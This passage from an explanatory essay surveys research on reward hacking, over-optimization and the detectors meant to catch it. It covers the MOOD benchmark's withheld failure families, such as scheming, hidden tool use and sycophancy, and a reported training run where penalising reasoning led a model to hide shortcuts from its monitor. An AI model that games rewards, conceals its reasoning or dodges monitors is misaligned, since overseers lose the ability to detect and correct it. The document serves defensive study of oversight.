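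We can also calculate how the search affects the quality of the replies. We assume that an ordinary draft's true value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that its score is the true value plus a random error with the same standard deviation. An overrated draft has a score of 8 and a true value of −10. The table gives the average true value of the reply the assistant sends.

| Drafts per letter | Original detector | Better detector |
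|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | −5.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | −10.0 | −5.3 |

Expanding the search improves the replies at first but eventually ruins them. With the better detector, quality still falls, but only at a larger search size.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A mild form of this happens even without overrated drafts. Among 1,000 ordinary drafts, the highest score averages 4.6, but the true value of the draft that gets it averages 2.3, because choosing the highest score also favors drafts with errors that raise their scores. That draft is still much better than a typical one.

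The extremal form of Goodhart's law is more dangerous. Score and value are correlated over the ordinary range, but the correlation does not hold at the very highest scores. A large search usually ends at those scores, but random drafts almost never reach them, so testing on random drafts provides little evidence about what happens there.

Reward hacking can be defined as a case where a proxy reward correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some reference policy, such as sending a random draft, but a policy that optimizes the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. With the original detector, the score has a correlation of 0.61 with true value across random drafts, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is far worse than a random one. Wang's check for warning signals, which rejects correlations below 0.3, would have accepted this score.

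### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers often limit optimization by penalising an agent for moving away from a reference policy. They measure the distance with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

where π(y) is the probability that the agent gives reply y and π₀(y) is its probability under the reference policy. Picking the best of N drafts produces a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) use in *Helping or Herding?* For 1,000 drafts this is 5.9. A limit of 5.9 would therefore allow the entire search that has a 63% chance of finding an overrated draft.

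An agent kept close to an imitation of a trusted person can still do things that person never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for Bayesian imitators, which average over many models of the person, weighted by how probable each one is. If no past letter settled whether the clerk would tell an insurer about a probable illness, the imitator might give 1% weight to a model in which the clerk always does. An agent that always reveals illnesses then has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator. That limit applies to the total over any number of letters, because after the first few such replies the imitator predicts more of them. The agent's divergence from the real clerk is infinite, because the clerk would never reveal an illness.

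The paper therefore recommends a pessimistic imitator, like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If the imitator considers enough models, staying close to it restricts the agent at least as much as staying close to the person would. A plain Bayesian imitator rules out an action only if the person would certainly never take it, while the pessimistic one rules it out if the person might never take it. An agent held close to the pessimistic imitator must be able to decline to act, so it may keep needing a person's help.

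### Ensembles with shared errors

Eisenstein's group tested whether an ensemble of reward models can prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. They made five reward models from each one for every task, for a total of 25 per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing summaries that are faithful to their source.

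The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like the training data, but they differed much more when choosing among new outputs. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries or answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, and using larger models didn't eliminate this disagreement. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to share errors.

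Ensembles helped on the Reddit task, where the researchers used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with ordinary ones. At the largest model size used for ensembles, summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the reward models and moved the agent much further from its starting point. The larger model's score sometimes fell while the training score rose, though this happened least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

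All members of the ensemble shared the remaining failures. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training, roughly half of the agent's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members did not reveal the failures.

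Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The three reward models that agreed about the unmarked health record made this kind of error. Optimization makes such errors more frequent by moving the agent's outputs towards them.

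The list-format answers present another problem for detectors. Lists were already common enough in the data that a single one would hardly look novel, and a detector that examines one answer at a time can't detect that there were unusually many. Likewise, an office that checks each reply separately could fail to notice that half its replies now mention customers' habits, when only a few did before.

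### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If high scores are least reliable on unfamiliar answers, a search could subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried this in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They adapted random network distillation, in which a network's error at copying another network measures novelty. Their predictor learned to copy part of the reward model's internal representation on typical answers. The search then selected the answer with the highest

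r − λ · (copying error),

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem in three sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly, first with the number of answers per problem that worked best and then with 512.

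| Problems | Reward model only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from a large search. On the two harder sets, the penalty only partly offset the harm from using the reward model, and the search did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer.

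Copying a random network, as in the original method, worked much less well than copying the reward model's features. At the best penalty weight, accuracy with 512 candidates was 74.9% for the random network and 81.0% for the reward model's features. Predictors that copied those features more accurately gave slightly worse results, probably because they copied the features well even on unfamiliar answers, as Burda and colleagues had feared.

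In one example from the study, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. But the answer also ignored the required format, and a format error is much easier to detect than an arithmetic error, so the penalty may have been detecting the format error. In the records office, a reply that reveals an illness could have the usual format, and the penalty might miss it.

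The test was also easier than one using an agent trained against the penalty, because the drafts came from a language model that had never received the penalty and so had not adapted to it. The study supports using an unfamiliarity penalty to choose among drafts, but provides no evidence that the penalty would still work after an agent had trained against it.

### Whether over-optimized answers look unusual

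A detector could easily catch reward hacking if the hacking always produced unusual answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that detectors can catch it this way, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained reward models with an information bottleneck, a training term that discards information irrelevant to people's preferences. They then used the Mahalanobis distance in the resulting compressed representation to measure how far each answer lay from the language model's answers before reinforcement learning. Answers that showed reward hacking lay much further out than normal ones across four language models and 15 datasets.

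The distance can also be used to check a whole batch of answers. If the original answers follow a bell-shaped distribution, the developer can calculate the distance that each has a 1% chance of exceeding. When far more than 1% of new answers exceed it, optimization has probably gone too far, and the developer can stop training. Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting the distance from the reward during training. For one Llama model, GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those from training without this penalty. On prompts about harm, it judged the answers from training with the penalty better 39% of the time and worse 16% of the time. On a set of general instructions, the two were almost even, at 28.6% and 27.6%.

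However, the outlier pattern did not appear in ordinary reward models. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that outliers in those models are not necessarily over-optimized answers. GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as reward hacking, based on common patterns. The result therefore shows that reward hacking stands out in a suitable representation when GPT-4 can recognise it, but not that subtler hacking does. A bottleneck trained on the office's original labels might also discard the health content, because the mark alone predicts every label.

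Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on people's preferences at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models, while tracking how many arithmetic problems it solved.

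| Conservatism | Distance from the reward model's training data | Ensemble disagreement | Damage from reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Medium | – | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| High | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most conservative version gave answers closest to the reward model's training data, but the reward models' scores differed most on its answers, and the measured damage was greatest. A novelty detector and a disagreement detector would have ranked the three versions in opposite orders.

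This evidence is weak. With only three settings, damage would increase in perfect order by chance one time in six. The researchers measured distance before the second stage of training, so the result doesn't show that answers moved nearer to familiar data as optimization went on. The damage figure adds up only the moments when the reward models' score had risen further than true performance, and for most of the training it had not. The paper's introduction and conclusion also contradict its distance measurement by describing the answers as further from the training data.

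The experiments show no consistent pattern in where over-optimized answers lie. These answers can be obvious outliers in one representation and go unnoticed in another. They can also look familiar individually, like the lists, or lie close to familiar data and still make reward models disagree. A builder can look for outliers but shouldn't treat finding none as a sign that the agent is pursuing the right goal.

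### When the detector's score enters training

Using a detector only to discard drafts doesn't change the assistant, so a detector that catches 90% of the overrated drafts today should catch about 90% of those written tomorrow. This changes if the office trains the assistant with a penalty for every alarm. The assistant can lower the penalty by no longer revealing illnesses or by revealing them in ways the detector misses, and training rewards both equally. If training eliminates every kind of overrated draft that the detector recognises, the detector will catch none of the rest, even though the office measured its recall at 90% before training.

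Google had an accident of this kind with a language model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts also applied to what it wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

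During the run, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers that accompany shortcuts increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

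These figures show how a monitor's reports could improve while the problem got worse. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and their number grew by 26%, as those features of the answers did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

After training, a monitor that caught every mention would raise 10% fewer alarms even though there were more shortcuts to catch, and its recall would fall from 89% to 64%. Someone who looked only at the number of alarms would conclude that training had helped. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

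More generally, models can learn to avoid triggering monitors.

### More capable agents

A more capable agent can consider more options and assess them better, which has the same effect as a larger search. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that language models find more shortcuts to high reward in training as they become more capable, even while also making real improvements. A fixed detector therefore protects less over time, even if its recall on randomly chosen cases stays the same.

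Some detectors may also start to miss more cases. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can work without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Better base models and some design changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its own tests of models before release, similarly finds that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

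A stronger model can also be a better detector, but an agent and a detector built from the same model may make the same errors.

### Keeping a detector independent

A detector protects against a reward model's errors only if it doesn't share them. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of drafts. If a detector misses 10% of these, 0.1% of all drafts are both overrated and unflagged. A second detector that also misses 10%, independently of the first, reduces this to 0.01%. In a search over 1,000 drafts, the chance of finding at least one unflagged error then falls from 63% to 9.5%. A second detector that misses exactly the same drafts as the first adds nothing, and one that relies on the same cue adds little.

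Detectors are more likely to make different errors if they come from different base models, labels and methods. The results from separately pretrained ensembles support this, but the list-format answers show that different pretraining isn't enough when all the models are trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem in their own evaluation, where a judge trained on that preference data detected less reward hacking than a separate language model not trained on it. An office should therefore evaluate its assistant with at least one detector that shares neither data nor a base model with the reward model.

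The office should also keep that detector's score out of the training objective. If an alarm goes off during training, staff can stop and look for the cause, such as a reward model that equates "private" with "marked". The detector can still provide a fairly independent check on whether they have corrected the reward model. But if staff train 20 versions of the assistant and release the one with the fewest alarms, they are also selecting for versions that the detector misses, though choosing among 20 exerts much less pressure than millions of training steps. Staff can reduce the problem further by keeping a second detector in reserve and never using its results to choose a version.

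Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. The Google run shows that this includes checking which text a penalty actually applies to. Developers could compare the share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention before and after training, as Google did, but they would need a way to recognise shortcuts from the answers alone.

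Random checks by people don't depend on any detector's score, and optimization can make them more likely to find errors. With the better detector in the example, only one random draft in 10,000 is an unflagged error, so checking random drafts would rarely find one. But when the assistant sends the best of 1,000 drafts, 9.5% of its replies contain such an error, and a clerk who checks 30 randomly chosen replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The clerk must check replies that have been sent or are about to be, because a sample of drafts would miss the effect of selection. The clerk must also recognise the error, which is harder if the reward model has learned to give high scores to whatever people find convincing.

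Finally, the office can limit how many drafts the assistant chooses from. With the original detector, sending the best of ten drafts gives better replies than sending the best of 1,000, and it takes less computation. The right limit depends on how many overrated drafts the detector misses. Nobody knows that number exactly, so the office would have to raise the limit gradually and check the replies at each step. Where a single mistake could do serious harm, the office can also let the assistant decline to answer and pass the letter to a clerk, as the pessimistic imitator does.

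## Testing a detector when the coming changes are unknown

If the office tests its detector on a collection of known errors to estimate how many it misses, the test will cover only the kinds of change that somebody has already thought of. For example, a good score on marked menus and unmarked health records shows that the detector can catch misplaced marks, but it is weak evidence that it will catch whatever goes wrong next year.

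Testing is harder with language models because developers have already trained models and safety filters on nearly every type of failure that anyone has described. A test built from published failures therefore partly measures how well a filter has memorized its training data. Finding a new type of failure is a research project in itself, and developers would soon train the next models on it.

### The MOOD benchmark

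Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own monitors on data that exclude seven known families of failure, then using those families as stand-ins for unknown ones. They call the benchmark MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

The main monitor is a safety classifier, a language model that they trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They combined it with two novelty detectors, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, in a weighted sum:

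score = classifier's score + λ · novelty score.

They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceeded it, and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They didn't use the withheld families for either choice. The table shows recall for monitors built on the model Gemma 2 9B.

| Withheld family | What the assistant does | Classifier alone | With both novelty detectors |
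|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | steers users into acting against their own interests | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | flatters users instead of telling them the truth | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | plans in its written reasoning to harm the user unnoticed | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | secretly runs software tools that the user didn't ask for | 2.8% | 2.2% |
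| Missing tools | claims success from a tool that failed or doesn't exist | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The published average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but it includes familiar kinds of unsafe conversations, 91% of which the classifier caught by itself. Across the seven withheld families alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%. An ensemble of five classifiers did no better than one, with a published average of 37.1%, because its members' scores were highly correlated. The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, adding both novelty detectors raised the published average by only 1.8 points.

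Random alarms on 1% of conversations would catch about 1% of every family, so the monitor did no better than chance on missing tools and insecure code, even with both novelty detectors. No method that learned only from the restricted data reached 20% on any of the last three families in the table. The best result, 14.7% on hidden tool use, came from a language model that graded each conversation against written rules.

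Even these figures may somewhat overstate the monitors' performance. MOOD's training data left out failures such as flattery and insecure code, but the underlying models had probably read about them during pretraining. To look for leaks, Feng and colleagues had another language model search samples of the data for each family's defining property. Depending on the family, it flagged 0.3% to 7.8% of the labelled training conversations. Most of these matches were mistakes, but the highest rate was for "controlling", the family that the monitors caught most often.

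The classifier alone flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations described earlier, while the Mahalanobis monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 examples cut the monitor's rate to 7.6% and left its average recall at 44.8%.

These false alarms can make the Mahalanobis monitor worse than chance. If 5% of an office's harmless conversations were in an unfamiliar language, the monitor would flag about 5.9% of all harmless conversations instead of 1%. Random alarms at that rate would catch 5.9% of each family, but the monitor caught only 2.7% of missing tools and 1.8% of insecure code. Adding the 20 examples would lower the alarm rate to 1.3%, and the monitor would again do slightly better than chance on both.

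### Larger models and more varied training

Feng and colleagues built the same monitors on six models. The table gives their average recall over the seven withheld families.

| Underlying model | Classifier alone | With both novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
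| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

The smallest Qwen monitor with novelty detectors did slightly better than a classifier about 20 times its size. Unlike the Qwen monitors, the combined Gemma monitor got worse as the model grew from 9 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that the largest Gemma model needed different training settings, since they used the same settings for every size.

Larger models mostly got better at detecting failures that smaller ones already caught fairly often. With both novelty detectors, the largest Qwen monitor still caught less than 1% of cases in each of the three hardest families. Its recall on scheming was 40%, compared with 43% for the smallest Qwen monitor.

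Training on more kinds of failure might also help, if it teaches a classifier to recognise failure in general. To test this, the researchers trained a pooled classifier on the original data plus six of the families, and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six classifiers, each trained on just one extra family, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The pooled classifier should catch more than the six separate ones if variety itself helps, but about as many if the gain comes only from one family resembling another.

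For Gemma 2 9B, the pooled classifier caught 82% of scheming, compared with 58% for the six separate classifiers, and 41% of hidden tool use, compared with 24%. On the other five families it was at most two points better, and on jailbreaks it was seven points worse. The comparison somewhat favours the separate classifiers, because each may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, giving a combined false alarm rate of up to 6%. But the stronger evidence against relying on variety is that the pooled classifier caught only 1.9% of insecure code and, when built on the largest Qwen model, 0.5% of hidden tool use.

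### What to withhold

Results depend heavily on what the tester counts as a family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) also withholds one family at a time, but its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four of its families are methods for extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, so the three used in training had the same purpose as the one withheld. The result is useful to someone who expects new versions of a known attack, but it doesn't show that the detector would catch an attack with another purpose.

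MOOD contains a similar pair, hidden tool use and missing tools. When Feng and colleagues added hidden tool use to the training data for Gemma 2 9B, recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. A tester who withheld only one of the two would have overestimated how well the classifier handles unfamiliar deception. In the records office, marked menus and unmarked health records belong together because both separate the mark from the content, so training a detector on one would help it detect the other.

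Case D needs a different kind of test because the file stays the same while the assistant's abilities change. The office could fit the detector using an old version of the assistant, freeze the detector, and then test it with a newer version on shopping files that only the newer version can interpret. MOOD doesn't include this kind of test, because something in the text changes in all seven of its families.

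A practical test could have six steps:

1. Group the known changes by what causes them, and withhold one whole group at a time from training, from unlabelled data and from the choice of method.
2. Fix the threshold and all other settings using familiar cases only.
3. Add harmless changes, such as a new language, and count the alarms they cause.
4. Compare the detector with random alarms at the same overall alarm rate.
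5. Report recall for every family, with the number of cases, and put the worst family beside the average.
6. Record when each alarm comes, and count it as a success only if someone could still prevent the harm.

The detector from the earlier office example caught 14% of case C and 67% of case D, for an average recall of about 40%. Random alarms at the same rate would catch 5% of each. So the detector beats chance on both, but reporting only the average would hide its poor recall on case C. With only 70 documents, its true recall on case C could be from about 8% to 24%.

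MOOD doesn't cover the sixth step, because it scores whole conversations. In one of its examples, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant first emails the user's stored data to someone else. An alarm at the end of that conversation would count as a success even though the data had already been sent. In CoinRun, too, the agent mostly asked for help after passing the coin, and asking at random did better. If 18 of the office's 30 correct alarms came after the document had left the building, useful recall would be 12%, not 30%.

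Even a careful version of this test covers only changes that somebody could name. The procedure keeps the detector from learning about those changes in advance, but the people who choose the families still know about them.

### Failures hidden by an average

A family can contain a group of cases that behaves differently from the rest. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such groups in standard tests of image and text classifiers. In these tests, models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on new data, which many researchers had taken as a sign that misleading features are rarely a serious problem.

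In one of the tests, models judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The researchers trained 1,800 models on X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on familiar images had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new ones. The researchers then searched for a large group of new images where this correlation was as low as possible, and found 55,000, about three-quarters of the set, where it was −0.60. On those images, the models that were most accurate on familiar data tended to be the least accurate. In a test on toxic online comments, the researchers found a negative correlation in a group of about half the set.

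Anyone who searches through enough subsets will find some odd ones, so the images were chosen using one set of models and the correlation was measured on others. The result held even when the two sets had entirely different designs, such as older image networks and transformers. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect. The X-ray group also contained a somewhat larger share of patients with certain conditions of the lung lining (68% against 61%). The size of the effect varies, and in a test with photographs and drawings, the group made up only 6% of the images.

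Another method selected the new images that lay farthest from the familiar ones in a network's representation. It consistently missed the groups with weak or negative correlations, because distance does not show which features a model uses to predict the label. A novelty detector would have the same weakness.

The study measured classifiers' accuracy rather than the recall of alarms, but an office could make the same mistake when it compares versions of a detector. Suppose an upgrade raises recall from 60% to 70% on nine-tenths of the breakdowns and lowers it from 50% to 10% on the rest. The upgrade looks like an improvement because overall recall rises from 59% to 64%. If the remaining tenth all comes from the staff clinic, the office should know that before installing the upgrade. It can't train thousands of models to search for such groups, but it can break down its results by department,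 recipient and type of document, and check whether recall falls in any group while overall recall rises.

### What zero misses can establish

Suppose the detector catches every breakdown in a test. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses each breakdown independently with probability p, the chance that it misses none of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

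p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With zero misses in 3,000 trials, the bound is just under 0.1%. Getting the bound that low takes at least about 2,995 trials without a miss, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates for errors in reading financial documents. A single miss in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

For the office, each trial has to be a real breakdown. It has about 100 a month, so collecting 3,000 would take two and a half years. Checking 3,000 ordinary documents is quicker, but it measures how common unflagged breakdowns are among all documents rather than the share of breakdowns the detector catches. If the office finds no unflagged breakdowns, it can conclude that they make up less than 0.1% of all documents. If 1% of all documents are breakdowns, the detector must then catch at least 90% of them.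 But if only one document in 10,000 is a breakdown, a detector that never raised an alarm would pass the same test 74% of the time.

The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 cases are 100 letters with 30 small variations each, and the detector gives the same result for every variation of a letter, the test contains only 100 separate trials and the bound is 3%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. A clean result on 299 prompts bounds the harm rate at 1%, so existing tests can be informative about common harms, but they are much less useful for rare ones. For example, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it barely helps a developer distinguish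 between the two rates. Kaur adds that the test inputs must resemble those in deployment, and that success must carry over beyond the test examples. A larger sample can't make up for failing either condition.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of case

The zero-failure bound treats all breakdowns as one type of event. An office may also want to know how likely the next document is to be of a kind that nobody has met before. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed with Alan Turing, is

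chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases).

If 30 kinds of document have each turned up exactly once among 10,000 documents, the estimated chance that the next document is of a new kind is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. This works because any of the 10,000 was equally likely to arrive last, and the last one would have been of a new kind only if no other document was of that kind. This is true of 30 of the 10,000. The office can therefore expect up to about 30 documents of new kinds among the next 10,000.

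According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/n. For 10,000 documents, the typical error could therefore be as large as 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the 0.3% estimate. The error here is probably much smaller, because the worst case requires far more than 30 one-off kinds, but the true value could still be above 0.3%.

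Somebody also has to define a "kind". If clerks file every shopping history under "purchases", the estimate will not rise when the assistant becomes able to infer illnesses from them. If they list many features per document instead, the estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example from software testing, where each run of a program can reach many pieces of code. After 99 runs, the program has reached four pieces exactly once, so the estimate is 4%. The next run reaches about 1,000 new pieces, and the estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or more than ten. They recommend counting the runs that contain at least one piece reached exactly once, which gives 3%. The office should likewise count the documents that contain at least one feature seen exactly once.

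A further problem arises if a builder recalculates the estimate after every case and stops as soon as it looks low, because some low values occur by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that stays valid however often the builder checks it. It works like a bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. In a simple version, the builder starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each trial by

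1 + λ(u − x),

where x is 1 if the trial reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the chance is really u or more, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below u. With u = 1% and λ = 1, this takes 302 trials without a new failure, almost the same as the zero-failure bound. But one new failure would wipe out 99% of the money, so the full method spreads it over many bet sizes and starting times.

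The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had helped sort the agents' failures into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using an automatic judge reduced the carefully checked labels needed to 896 but increased the sessions needed to 8,943. Even a loose guarantee requires a lot of testing because a realistic agent fails in so many ways.

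### When the agent's choices change the cases

Both calculations assume that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. An agent can unintentionally break this assumption. If the records assistant delays marked documents, busy staff may stop marking them, and case C will become more common than it was in the test.

Searching for high-scoring replies has a much larger effect. With the better detector in the earlier example, one random draft in 10,000 contained an unflagged error, but 9.5% of replies did when each was chosen from 1,000 drafts. A test that found no unflagged errors in 3,000 random drafts would correctly bound the rate for drafts at 0.1%, but the rate for chosen replies would be about 95 times that bound.

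The Good–Turing estimate can fail in the same way. If a random draft has a 0.3% chance of being of a kind absent from the test, 1,000 independent drafts have a 95% chance of including at least one such draft. If these drafts also get the highest scores, perhaps because the reward model has never learned to penalise them, nearly every selected reply will be of a new kind.

Software testers have studied a related problem in greybox fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to other software and concentrate on inputs like those that have reached new code. A fuzzer's discoveries therefore change what it tries next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators then substantially underestimate the remaining risk, because the chance of finding a particular error rises over time. An engineer who trusted these estimators might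 stop even though reaching the target risk would take orders of magnitude more testing. The bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, according to *STADS* (2018), but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that it still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. An assistant that keeps gaining new abilities might never reach the phase where discoveries slow down.

Kaur points out that an agent that can recognise a test might adopt a single strategy for the whole evaluation. The 3,000 clean trials would then all reflect one decision to behave well, and another 3,000 would add little evidence.

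Testers can correct statistically for changes they know about. If a test deliberately includes letters from insurers five times as often as the office receives them, each failure on such a letter can count one-fifth as much. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues allows this correction if the ratio is known and has an upper limit. They call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, because past cases then carry no information about future ones.

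The office can reduce the mismatch by testing selected replies instead of drafts, under normal conditions. It should restart the count whenever it changes the model, the tools or the number of drafts. If it upgrades the assistant every quarter and its clerks have time to check 500 replies per version, even finding no errors only shows that the error rate is below about 0.6%.
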